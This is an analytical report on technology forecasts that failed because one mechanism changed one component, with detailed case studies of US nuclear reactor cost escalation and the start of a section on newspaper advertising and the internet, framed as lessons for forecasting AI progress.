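# Technology forecasts overturned by a single mechanism, and what they show about forecasting AI

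## How a forecast is built from parts, and how one mechanism can overturn it

Technology forecasters estimate what a technology will cost, how well it will perform, how many people will use it and how soon. Governments use these estimates to plan power stations, and companies use them to decide what to build. Some forecasts have missed by a wide margin even though most of their figures were sound, because a single process that had played little or no part in the experience the forecasters drew on changed one figure enough to decide the result. For example, American nuclear reactor costs rose when planners expected them to fall, and newspapers lost much of their advertising to the internet. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) run the same risk, since they too extend past trends into conditions that may differ from the ones that produced the trends.

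### Components and precedents

A forecaster who wants one number, such as yearly sales of a new product, can guess it outright or combine smaller estimates, called component forecasts. Each component forecast estimates one quantity, such as a price, and is based on a precedent, a past case or trend that gives a reason to expect one value over another. A company with a new household device might estimate the number of households from census trends, the share that will buy from the spread of an earlier appliance, and the price from similar goods already in the shops, then multiply the three.

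AI forecasts can have the same structure. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), describes a well-known example that Ajeya Cotra made in 2020. Cotra estimated how quickly the industry's access to computing power was growing, and how much computing it would take to train artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as a person across most kinds of work. The arrival date can then be calculated from these two estimates with simple arithmetic.

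Breaking a question into parts helps most when people have little sense of the answer. For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper. Some directly guessed quantities such as the yearly number of American car accidents, while others estimated the parts of a calculation that would give the same number. Each estimate's error ratio was the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller, so a perfect estimate scored 1. On car accidents, the direct guesses had an average error ratio of 93, compared with 1.9 for the estimates built from parts. Building estimates from parts was more accurate on five of the six very large quantities.

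Splitting the problem into parts made estimates worse for three of the four small quantities. For the yearly number of Argentine immigrants to the United States, it raised the error ratio from about 5 to 47. Participants disagreed about the parts of that calculation as widely as they did about the total, so the parts were no more reliable a basis for an estimate. These were questions about almanac facts, which are easier to estimate than the future, but the same arithmetic applies to forecasts. Forecasters who split a problem hope that errors in the parts will partly cancel, but MacGregor and Armstrong point out that errors in the same direction compound. Two components that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

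### How much of a miss each component explains

When a forecast adds up its parts, a large error in one part can have a much smaller effect on the total. If a budget has ten equal items and the planner estimates one of them at ten times its true value, the total comes out 1.9 times what it should be. When a forecast multiplies its parts, the same tenfold error makes the result ten times too high, however accurate the other factors are. Only an opposite error of about the same size could hide it.

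Logarithms make it possible to divide up the blame. Suppose the forecast has the form Y = a × b × c. Write *f* for the forecast value and *o* for the outcome. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so

ln(Y*f* / Y*o*) = ln(a*f* / a*o*) + ln(b*f* / b*o*) + ln(c*f* / c*o*)

Each term on the right is the log error of one component. It is zero if the estimate was right, positive if it was too high and negative if it was too low. An estimate that is double the true value has a log error of +0.69, one that is half the true value has −0.69, and one that is ten times the true value has +2.30.

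In an example with invented numbers, the company selling the household device expects 30% of 100 million households to buy it at $200, for revenue of $6 billion. There turn out to be 110 million households, 28% of them buy, and the price is $20.

| Component | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 100 million | 110 million | 0.91 | −0.10 |
| Share that buys | 30% | 28% | 1.07 | +0.07 |
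| Price | $200 | $20 | 10 | +2.30 |
| Revenue | $6 billion | $0.62 billion | 9.7 | +2.28 |

The price error is about 2.30 in log terms, slightly more than the total log error of about 2.28, because the two small errors together partly offset it. Correcting only the price changes the forecast to 100 million × 30% × $20 = $0.6 billion, which is within 3% of the outcome. If the company had instead got the number of households and the share of buyers exactly right but kept its $200 price, it would have forecast $6.16 billion, exactly ten times the outcome.

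Splitting the error in dollars works less well. The forecast was $5.38 billion too high. Correcting the price alone removes $5.4 billion, correcting the share alone removes $0.4 billion, and correcting the households alone adds $0.6 billion. Together these corrections remove $5.2 billion, leaving $0.18 billion that can't be assigned to any single component. Analysts who break down changes in a country's energy use have the same problem, and Bektas's *Log-Mean Divisia Index Method* describes a logarithmic technique that leaves no remainder.

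The split shows which part of the forecast is wrong but not why. If a price falls tenfold, the log error is 2.30 whether somebody found a cheaper material or a rival began giving the product away.

### Three tests

In this report, a mechanism is a specific causal process that changes one or more components of a forecast, such as safety rules that add work to every reactor. A mechanism usually has a driver, the measurable quantity that makes it stronger or weaker. For safety rules, the driver might be the number of requirements in force. An overturned forecast is one that failed mainly because one mechanism changed one component while the others came out roughly as expected. A failed forecast counts as overturned if it passes three tests.

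1. The other components came out close to their forecasts.
2. Correcting the one component removes most of the error in the total.
3. The mechanism that changed this component was absent from the precedents the forecaster used, or negligible in them.

The household device passes the first two tests, but the table doesn't show whether it passes the last. If a rival gave away an equivalent, and no earlier appliance had faced a free competitor, the forecast was overturned. If devices of this kind routinely lose 90% of their price within a few years, the company just misread its precedents.

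The first test is still needed because the second can miss errors that offset each other. Suppose the company had estimated twice the true number of households and half the true share that would buy. Those errors cancel, so correcting the price would still repair the total, even though two of the three components would be badly wrong.

Errors do cancel like this in practice. O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, checked two decades of projections by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy. Energy consumption is the product of gross domestic product (GDP) and energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of output. Projections 10 to 13 years ahead missed total consumption by only about 4% on average. Yet at horizons of ten years or more, the GDP projections were more than 15% too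 high and the energy intensity projections more than 15% too low. Correcting only the GDP figures would have made the totals less accurate. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) describes a similar effect in electricity prices, which stayed close to projections partly because cheap natural gas and cheaper-than-expected renewable power offset rising capital and compliance costs. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the precedents behind it were sound, and anyone who looks only at failed totals will overlook components that a new mechanism had already changed.

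Climate scenarios are a real example of a forecast error that comes from one component but does not meet the definition. The usual formula for emissions multiplies population, GDP per person, energy intensity, and carbon intensity, which is the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy. Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, compared the baseline scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which model a future without climate policies, with events from 2005 to 2017. Emissions grew more slowly than in 83% of the baselines from the panel's fifth assessment. For each factor, they subtracted the observed yearly growth rate, in logarithms, from the projected one, which is equivalent to the log-error split per year.

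The projections for population and worldwide energy intensity came out close, although the energy intensity figure combined regional errors that offset each other. Projections were too high in the rich countries of the OECD and too low in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Most of the miss came from GDP per person, which grew more slowly than the scenarios projected. Leaving out the recession years 2008 and 2009 nearly eliminates the growth error in the OECD but changes little in most other regions, and recessions are a regular part of the economic record. Burgess and colleagues also note that past economic forecasts have tended to run high. The miss looks like an ordinary error in one component, and no new mechanism is needed to explain it.

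### Why hindsight blurs the precedents

To decide whether a mechanism was negligible in the precedents, a historian has to read the old evidence as a forecaster could have, without knowing the result. People seem to be bad at this. The classic demonstration is *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. Some students saw only the account. Others also saw a sentence reporting one of the outcomes as fact, and for most of them the report was false.

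Readers without a report put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, and readers who had "learned" of a British victory put it at 57%. Readers gave a higher probability to all 24 outcomes that Fischhoff reported in the experiment, and on average a report roughly doubled the odds. A report also changed which facts readers considered relevant. Students in another group rated the relevance of the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8 out of 7 if they believed the British had won, and 4.1 if they believed the Gurkas had. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

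Hindsight bias can distort how we judge a failed forecast in two ways. It can make faint traces of the winning mechanism in the old record look like plain warnings, so that a forecast that new conditions overturned seems careless. It can also make the evidence for rival causes look unimportant, so that a failure with several causes seems to have had only one. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the extreme case as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

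Repeat studies of the original finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three. A 2021 repeat of the second experiment, with 890 participants, found a moderate bias, with a mean difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed to reproduce it. The doubling of the odds may therefore be a poor guide to how far hindsight distorts any particular judgement. However large the bias is, the practical remedy is to rely on documents from before the outcome. If somebody was recording the mechanism's driver at the time, a historian can look up its value on the date of the forecast instead of trusting an impression of what was obvious.

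### Why a list of famous failures gives no frequency

A list of twenty notorious forecasts that all pass the three tests doesn't show how common such forecasts are, because the twenty could have been chosen from forty forecasts or four thousand. The list also leaves out forecasts that held up even though a similar mechanism had appeared, because people tend to forget them. And a miss with one cause probably makes a better story than a miss with five, which would bias the list further toward the pattern it is supposed to establish.

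Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases by their outcome. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes retested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases selected without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed in all three. The warning against this practice has limits, and the article *Insights and Pitfalls* traces some of the disputes over it to disagreement about which cases should be compared. For forecasting, the cases to compare are fairly clear: forecasts of a similar kind made over the same period, including the ones that turned out well.

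Cases that others have attributed to one mechanism need checking too. Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation holds that established firms lose to simpler, cheaper products that improve until they take over the market. For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, King and Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had used as examples, without raising the theory until the end. According to the experts, only seven cases (9%) showed all four of the theory's main elements. In 60 cases, the established firms had not been offering more than their customers needed, a step the theory relies on. The experts instead pointed to factors such as legacy costs, changing economies of scale and shifts in society.

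Requiring all four elements is strict, and an expert can be wrong about a case. The 9% figure is also not an estimate of how common disruption is, since King concedes in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* that the 77 cases are neither random nor representative. Still, if examples picked by the theory's own proponents fit it this loosely, a story about one mechanism needs checking against the components before anyone counts it as an example.

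Detailed histories of nuclear power, newspapers and other industries can show how a mechanism took hold. Warnings that people gave in advance, including mistaken ones, help show whether anyone could have identified it. Counts across many forecasts help estimate how often a single mechanism overturns one, and experiments test when people should override a usual forecast. The record of AI forecasts gives the most direct evidence on AI.

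## Nuclear power in the United States: forecasts, costs and the part played by safety rules

The United States had one commercial reactor in 1960 and 109 in 1993, but the Atomic Energy Commission had forecast many times more. The commission was the federal agency that promoted and licensed civilian reactors until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing in the mid-1970s. Safety and environmental rules multiplied while plants were under construction, and they explain much of the rise in cost. They explain less of the shortfall in capacity, which is often blamed on them alone, because electricity demand also grew far more slowly than forecasters expected.

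### The Commission's forecasts and the record

Capacity is the power a plant can deliver at full output. A large reactor of the 1970s had a capacity of about 1,000 megawatts (MW), or 1 gigawatt (GW). In 1962 the Commission estimated that the country would have 40,000 MW of nuclear capacity by 1980. It then raised the estimate three times in five years, according to the magazine Resources.

| Year of forecast | Nuclear capacity expected in 1980 (MW) |
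|---|---|
| 1962 | 40,000 |
| 1964 | 60,000–90,000 |
| 1966 | 80,000–110,000 |
| 1967 | 120,000–170,000, most likely about 150,000 |

The revisions followed real orders. At the end of October 1967, utilities had 16 working plants with a total capacity of about 2,800 MW. Another 71 were under construction, on order or announced, and would bring the total to more than 58,000 MW. Under the 1967 forecast, reactors would make up close to 30% of American generating capacity by 1980, up from little more than 1%.

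Capacity grew fast, from about 1,000 MW at the end of 1966 to 39,815 MW across 59 units at the end of 1976 (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978, *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*). But to reach 150,000 MW by 1980, the industry would have had to add almost three times as much in four years as it had added in the previous ten. In May 1994, fourteen years after the target date, capacity was 99,000 MW, still below the bottom of the 1967 range (Gielecki and Hewlett, 1994, *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*).

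The Commission's 1972 forecast for the year 2000 missed by more. According to a paper from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the forecast range was 825 to 1,500 GW and the outcome was 98 GW, so the forecast was 8 to 15 times too high. The paper also cites a similar official forecast of 1,200 GW, which included almost 700 GW of growth in the 1990s, a decade in which capacity fell slightly.

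### Prices that did not cover the cost

A nuclear plant costs more to build than a coal plant but much less to fuel, so the forecasts depended on construction staying cheap enough for the fuel savings to make up the difference. In the mid-1960s, utilities had almost no experience of building large reactors, so they relied on the prices that manufacturers quoted.

In December 1963, General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt, when coal plants cost between $110 and $160. It was a "turnkey" contract, under which the manufacturer designed and built the plant, took it through licensing and handed it over at a fixed price. General Electric and Westinghouse sold 13 units this way before withdrawing the offer in 1966. The utilities reported a combined cost of $1.25 billion for those units, while a later estimate for the Commission put the builders'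 true cost at $2.33 billion. Montgomery and Quirk call the implied loss of nearly $1.1 billion an educated guess, though they have little doubt that both companies lost heavily.

The turnkey prices still shaped expectations. Utilities ordered dozens of reactors in 1966 and 1967 on ordinary contracts, which left them to bear any overruns, and their cost estimates stayed close to the turnkey prices. There were already signs of trouble. *Resources* reported a suspicion that manufacturers were selling below cost, and noted that quoted equipment prices had risen by perhaps 30% since 1966. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a large federal power producer, chose reactors over coal in 1966 but a year later judged the two about equal in cost.

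Gielecki and Hewlett report the overnight costs of 75 plants on which work began between 1966 and 1977. An overnight cost is the cost of building a plant excluding interest, as if it were built in one night. The figures are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt, so general inflation does not explain the increase in cost.

| Construction began | Plants | Estimate at the start | Final cost | Final cost ÷ estimate |
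|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 2.7 |

Utilities learned from the overruns and raised their opening estimates 2.7-fold over the decade. But final costs rose 3.4-fold, so the estimates never caught up. Even when a plant was 90% complete, the utility's estimate was about 14% too low on average.

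### Learning rates above and below zero

Engineers usually expect a product to get cheaper as producers gain experience with it. The standard formula makes cost a power of cumulative output:

C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b)

Here x is everything built so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b is a constant that sets how fast cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the share of the cost that disappears with each doubling:

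LR = 1 − 2^(−b)

A learning rate below zero is called negative learning. It means that cost rises as producers build more.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) report in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* that published learning rates for reactors usually lie between 1% and 10%, meaning that cost falls by that percentage with each doubling of capacity. Under a 2007 guideline from an international forum on advanced reactors, estimators are to assume that total cost falls by 6% with each doubling after the first 8 GW. But when Eash-Gates and colleagues fitted the learning-rate formula to 107 American plants, they got −115%, meaning that cost more than doubled with each doubling of capacity.

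| Doublings of capacity | Total built | Cost at a learning rate of 6% | Cost at a learning rate of −115% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2× | 0.94 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 4× | 0.88 | 4.62 |
| 3 | 8× | 0.83 | 9.94 |

After three doublings, a planner using the guideline would expect a plant to cost 17% less than at the start. On the American trend it would cost almost ten times as much as at the start, so the estimate would be too low by a factor of 12.

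The fit doesn't show that building reactors made them more expensive. Capacity and time increased together, so the fit can't separate the effect of experience from that of everything else that changed over those years, including the rules. It could also hide individual designs that got cheaper, so Eash-Gates and colleagues plotted separately the four standard designs that had passed 8 GW, the point at which the 6% guideline applies. Costs rose for all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Plants of the same nominal design differed from site to site, though, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of building the same plant repeatedly.

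### From a new rule to a higher cost

A utility needed a permit to start building and a separate licence to run the finished plant. Several years passed between the two, and the Commission could change its requirements in the meantime.

The first large change came in 1971. In a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court held that under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 the Commission had to consider all of a plant's environmental effects before licensing it. The Commission then required a new environmental impact statement for every plant not yet in operation. By October 1972, according to the trade magazine *Electrical World*, the ruling had delayed 48 plants.

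The Commission was also tightening its safety standards and applying them to plants already under construction. According to Montgomery and Quirk, new requirements for emergency cooling of the reactor core added about $4 million to the cost of a typical plant, and changes to cooling-water intakes, noise control and similar features added about $12 million. A 1974 Commission study estimated that the safety and environmental changes from 1971 to 1973 added a total of about $90 million to the cost of a 1,000 MW plant.

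The number of regulatory guides, which set out acceptable ways of designing and building a plant, is a rough measure of the growth in safety rules that drove the mechanism. It rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a count the energy analyst Charles Komanoff made for a 1981 book, cited in Pielke (2026), *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

When a requirement changed, engineers had to revise the drawings. If crews had already poured the concrete or run the pipes, they sometimes had to tear out the work and redo it. Changes to one system could put its pipes or cables in the way of another, requiring more redesign. Utilities hired more engineers to produce the documents and more supervisors to check the work. The last update of the Department of Energy's cost database, in 1988, attributes much of the rise to this sequence, and adds that managers became preoccupied with inspections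 and that workers' morale suffered.

All of this took time, and the wait from applying for a construction permit to commercial operation lengthened from about five years for units finished in 1967 to nine for those finished in 1976. A utility pays interest on a half-built plant, so delay is expensive even if the design doesn't change. Interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun a decade later. Overnight cost excludes interest, so the table of 75 plants understates what the delays cost their owners.

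In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing licences for a time and then imposed hundreds of new requirements on finished and unfinished plants. Eash-Gates and colleagues measured how much steel and concrete workers installed per hour at nuclear sites and found a steep drop between 1979 and 1980.

### How much of the rise came from the rules

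Montgomery and Quirk wrote in January 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident could influence their account. They compared two explanations. The first was that outside groups, such as environmentalists and local governments, used licensing hearings to demand stricter conditions. The second was that the young industry had taken on more orders than its suppliers, workers and regulators could handle.

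Montgomery and Quirk's evidence from before 1970 favours bottlenecks as the explanation. A 1970 survey in *Electrical World* recorded labour trouble at 28 delayed plants, slow licensing at 25 and late delivery of the reactor's pressure vessel at 21. Licensing slowed even for uncontested plants, whose permits took under 9 months on average for applications made in 1966 and over 28 months for those made in 1970. Montgomery and Quirk think changes to the licensing process were the main cause from 1970 onwards, with bottlenecks second.

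They also estimated that reactor costs would have risen by perhaps 60% between 1972 and 1976 if they had followed construction prices and interest rates. Reactor costs actually rose by 136%. In log terms, construction prices and interest rates account for a little over half of that rise, and causes specific to nuclear power account for the rest. These are reported costs in the dollars of the day, unlike the inflation-adjusted figures in the table above.

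Eash-Gates and colleagues had better data for the following decade. The Department of Energy had kept cost estimates for one standard Westinghouse plant, divided into 61 accounts, each covering a component or service. The researchers calculated each account's share of the rise in the plant's total cost between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs contributed 72% of the rise. These are the costs of supporting construction, such as engineering offices, site supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. Direct costs pay for the plant's physical parts and the labour to install them.

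The reactor design stayed the same, so a bigger or better reactor cannot be the main reason for the rise. However, the result does not show that rules caused 72% of it. Pielke plausibly links the indirect costs largely to regulatory reviews and design changes, but a supervisor's salary counts as an indirect cost whether a new rule or a missing crane caused the delay. In a survey of workers at six plants, craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management and workflow. Missing materials and tools accounted for 27% of the lost time.

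To get closer to causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled one part of the plant, the containment building, which is the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. For each part of the structure, the cost per watt is

(volume ÷ plant output) × (material share × material price + wage ÷ installation rate)

The installation rate is the volume of material that workers put in place per hour. The study divided the change in cost among this rate and the other variables, using a logarithmic method like the one Bektas describes. It then used patents, engineering papers and site records to judge what had changed each variable.

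Between 1976 and 1987 the building's design did not change, but workers installed steel 40% more slowly and concrete 50% more slowly, while installation rates across the construction industry fell by only about 14%. Between 1987 and 2017, Westinghouse moved to a new reactor design, the AP1000, whose steel shell is five times as thick. This period accounted for 80% of the building's total cost increase.

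Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the increase over the full four decades to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site, and another 30% to research and redesign. They attribute the remaining 40% or so to a general worsening of performance on site, including poor morale and supply problems.

The 30% figure is a weak guide to the failed forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s, because the building's direct costs made up only 3–4% of a plant's total and most of the increase came after 1987, when those forecasts had already failed. The rules probably account for more than 30%, because Eash-Gates and colleagues count the effect of stricter quality-assurance standards under research and redesign, and they note that rules may have contributed indirectly to the worsening on site. Their study gives no basis for saying how much more.

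The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that advocates nuclear power, gives the rules a much larger role in its essay *It's the Regulation, Stupid*. The essay argues that costs rose in two steps, each after a major revision of the rules. Reactors finished after the Calvert Cliffs revisions cost about 25% more than earlier ones and took more than two years longer to build. Reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long. The essay accepts that other causes contributed, including inflation, varied designs and utility regulation that let owners pass costs on to customers.

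The timing is good evidence that the rules mattered, and a jump of 2.8 times is hard to explain without them. It is weaker evidence of how much they mattered, because the plants affected by the accident had also started later, and many of their owners had already slowed construction for financial reasons. The essay also says that licensing stopped for two years after Calvert Cliffs, but Montgomery and Quirk list 12 units that received construction permits in 1971 and 1972.

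Plants built under the same national rules also differed widely in cost. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of the 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus that produced the 2.8 figure, gives the example of St. Lucie 2 in Florida. It took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while the most expensive plants of the period cost nearly $11,000. New rules raised construction costs, but how much a plant overran also depended on who was building it.

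### Reactors in other countries

Nuclear costs also rose in France, which suggests that American rules were not the whole cause of the increase in the United States. France is the closest comparison because one state-owned utility, Électricité de France, ordered standardised reactors in large batches under steady regulation. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970–2000*, estimated that the real cost per kilowatt rose about 3.5 times between the first reactors and the last. The published article, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), describes this as "negative learning by doing".

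Grubler had no cost data for individual reactors, so he spread the programme's total spending for each year over the reactors under construction, using assumptions about how spending rises and falls during a project. Across 24 versions of these assumptions, his estimates of the increase in costs ranged from 3 to 4.2 times. He considers safety improvements a small factor. He thinks the main causes were that the utility wanted larger reactors, the equipment makers wanted more French parts, and the atomic research agency wanted a fully French design. Reactors in the last series, which used that French design, took about ten and a half years each to build, compared with just over five for those in the first.

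Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, repeated Grubler's analysis with construction costs from the French Court of Auditors and found a smaller rise. Larger reactors cost more, but building the same type repeatedly brought costs down. Their data are better than Grubler's inferred costs, so his factor of 3.5 is probably too high. In both studies, moving to bigger designs raised costs, and this increase didn't require a surge of new rules like the one in the United States.

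South Korea was the only country with a continuous decline in reactor costs among the seven covered by the 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, which included 349 reactors, 58% of all those built worldwide. In 2010 dollars, Pielke puts the cost at about $3,500 per kilowatt for the first Korean reactor, begun in 1972, and $1,690 for two begun in 1997. The most recent in the data cost slightly more, between $1,762 and $2,061. One company owns, designs and builds Korea's reactors, and from 1984 it built the same standard design repeatedly.

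Pielke cites a 2025 study by Liu, He, Qiu and Kammen of China's 58 operating reactors. Daya Bay, which China began in 1987 with imported French technology, cost about $5,180 per kilowatt, and the most recent domestic design cost about $1,300. Liu and colleagues found that the share of Chinese-made components predicted a plant's cost better than anything else, since local parts cost about half as much as imported ones.

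Eash-Gates and colleagues point out that independently verified cost data from China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing, and the Korean figures come from the company that builds the reactors. If these figures are even roughly right, rising cost isn't inherent in the technology. Pielke concludes that the American rise was a policy choice. The comparison broadly supports that, but it doesn't isolate the effect of safety rules, because the countries with cheaper reactors also differed from the United States in having one buyer, few designs and a steady flow of orders to suppliers.

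### Electricity demand

Forecasters in the early 1970s also had to predict how much electricity the country would use. Demand had grown by 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973, a rate that doubles demand about every nine years. Oil prices then rose sharply, homes and factories became more efficient, and the economy moved away from heavy industry. According to Gielecki and Hewlett, growth averaged only 2.9% a year from 1974 to 1993.

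The American Academy paper shows several models from the early 1970s that projected total American energy use in 2000. Nearly all were far too high because they extended trends from a period of cheap oil. The only one that came close was by the physicist Amory Lovins, who designed it to show that a future powered by renewable energy was possible, not to extend current trends.

When electricity demand slowed, utilities ordered fewer plants of every kind. The timing suggests that slower demand reduced reactor orders more than rising costs did. Reactor orders rose from 15 in 1970 to 38 in 1972 and were 37 in 1973, even though cost estimates were already climbing. Coal was also getting more expensive, which kept reactors attractive. In 1974 electricity demand stalled, and owners delayed 36% of all units under construction, mostly because they no longer needed the power so soon or could not finance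 construction. In 1975 and 1976 together, utilities ordered 7 reactors and cancelled 16. As of 1994, builders had finished none of the reactors ordered after 1973.

Weak demand and rising construction costs made each other worse. A utility that slowed construction because of weak demand paid more interest and was more likely to face new rules before it finished. Higher construction costs raised electricity prices, which gave customers a reason to use less.

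French forecasters also overestimated electricity demand, but France kept building reactors. In 1973 the commission advising the French government forecast that the country would consume 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, and it consumed about 430. France ended up with more reactors than it needed. American utilities had to raise money from investors and get approval from state regulators, so they cancelled reactors.

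### One mechanism or two

The Commission's forecast for 2000 does not count as overturned by a single mechanism, because demand also fell far short of expectations. If demand had kept growing at 8.3% a year from 1973 to 2000, it would have ended up about four times as high as it would have at 2.9%. The Commission's forecast was 8 to 15 times too high, so by this rough calculation demand explains between half and two-thirds of the error on a log scale.

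Correcting demand alone would have cut the forecast to roughly 210–380 GW, still two to four times the outcome. Correcting only the cost of reactors would have left the forecast four times too high, even if cost explains all the error that demand does not. These estimates assume that the Commission extended the old growth rate unchanged and that the new rate lasted until 2000. They also treat cost and demand as separate, although each affected the other. If the Commission assumed a somewhat lower growth rate, demand would explain less of the error but would still be a large second error.

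Safety rules were negligible in the precedents, as the test requires, at least for the 1967 forecast. Forecasters then had turnkey prices, which hid overruns from the buyer, and experience with coal plants, where bigger units had brought cheaper power. Neither included the cost of changing a reactor's design halfway through construction. The 1972 forecast is harder to excuse. The Calvert Cliffs ruling was already a year old, and the Commission's own cost estimate had risen from $250 per kilowatt in 1969 to $350 in January 1971, partly because of new safety requirements. A few analysts warned during the 1970s that costs would keep rising.

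The precedents also included no oil shock like that of 1973. The capacity forecast therefore failed because of two new mechanisms, one that mainly affected cost and another that mainly affected demand.

A forecast of construction cost alone comes closer to the definition of a forecast overturned by a single mechanism. Indirect costs explain most of the increase from 1976 to 1987. Safety rules drove a good part of those costs, and the early precedents contained little of either. But bottlenecks had already raised costs before 1970, and poor site management kept adding to them. Safety rules were probably the largest single cause of the rise after 1970, though nobody has measured their share well enough to say that they caused most of it.

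### A new forecast from the old plants

In September 2026, Komanoff and James Boucher published *Beyond Vogtle*, a forecast of what the next American reactors will cost. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, commissioned the study. Its title refers to two AP1000 reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the only reactors that American companies have both planned and finished since the 1990s. Komanoff spoke at a large anti-nuclear rally in Washington in May 1979 but now supports building more reactors (Komanoff 2026, *Nuclear Power*).

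The forecast's main precedent is the group of 47 reactors that utilities finished between the Three Mile Island accident and 2000. Heatmap News' *Nuclear Is Cheaper Than We Think It Is* (2026) reports that these cost an average of $8,200 per kilowatt, adjusted with an index of utility construction prices. Komanoff and Boucher expect new reactors to cost that much or less on average, and put the chance of another plant as expensive as Vogtle at under 2%. They blame Vogtle's cost on its lead owner, Georgia Power, which they say also mismanaged two earlier reactors at the same site.

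The precedent is a sensible choice given what went wrong in the 1960s. Builders finished those 47 plants when the rules were most disruptive, so the average already includes the cost of that disruption. If regulators now leave designs alone during construction, costs could well be lower. Vogtle offers some support for this, since its second new unit cost less than its first.

The precedent may still lack a mechanism that matters now, the industry's loss of experience. In the 1980s its crews, engineers and suppliers had worked on dozens of reactors, but most of that experience was gone by the time of Vogtle. No American builder started a reactor between the accident and 2009. Pielke cites a 2024 Department of Energy report that attributes Vogtle's overruns to an inexperienced workforce, late deliveries, incomplete engineering and components that failed 40–80% of their tests. The other new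 project of the period, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, used the same reactor design, and its owners abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Because both new projects went so badly, an estimate of under 2% relies heavily on Georgia Power being an exception.

The comparison with Vogtle may also overstate the gap. Heatmap News puts Vogtle at $16,350 per kilowatt, twice the old plants' average of $8,200, which excludes interest. Pielke puts Vogtle's total cost at about $35 billion, or roughly $15,700 per kilowatt, and about $10,800 without interest. If Heatmap's figure includes interest, the old plants were perhaps a quarter cheaper than Vogtle, rather than half.

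## Newspapers and the internet: why the record of older media misled

American newspapers took in $49.4 billion from advertisers in 2005 and $9.8 billion in 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023). Before this decline, many people in the business expected newspapers to adapt to the internet as they had to radio and television. This forecasting error was simpler than the one about nuclear capacity, where forecasters got both cost and demand wrong. For years readership stayed fairly close to its old trend, while the amount advertisers paid to reach each reader collapsed. The internet explains most of that collapse. Craigslist, which usually gets the blame, explains only a small part of the measured loss.

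### What radio and television did to newspapers

Germans call the belief that old media survive new ones Riepl's law, after Wolfgang Riepl, a newspaper editor in Nuremberg. In a 1913 study of how news travelled in the ancient world, he observed that newer and better media never completely drive out well-established ones, which find other uses instead. Mathias Döpfner, the chief executive of the publisher Axel Springer, relied on this law in 2006. He argued that the internet would not replace newspapers, because newspapers had not replaced books and neither radio nor television had replaced newspapers.

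Riepl's law has held up as a claim about whether a medium survives. American dailies still had a weekday circulation of about 21 million in 2022, print and digital combined. But a publisher also needs to know what it will earn, and a newspaper can survive on a fifth of its former advertising revenue, with far fewer reporters.

The older record was also less reassuring than Döpfner's version of it. Raff's *Newspaper advertising expenditures* divides American newspaper advertising into retail advertising from local shops, national advertising from brands sold across the country, and classified advertising, which consists of small notices grouped by subject, such as jobs, cars and homes. National brands supplied 25% of the total in 1950, when few homes had a television, and 12% in 1995. Television probably caused the decline, since it suited national brands well, although the figures alone cannot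 prove it.

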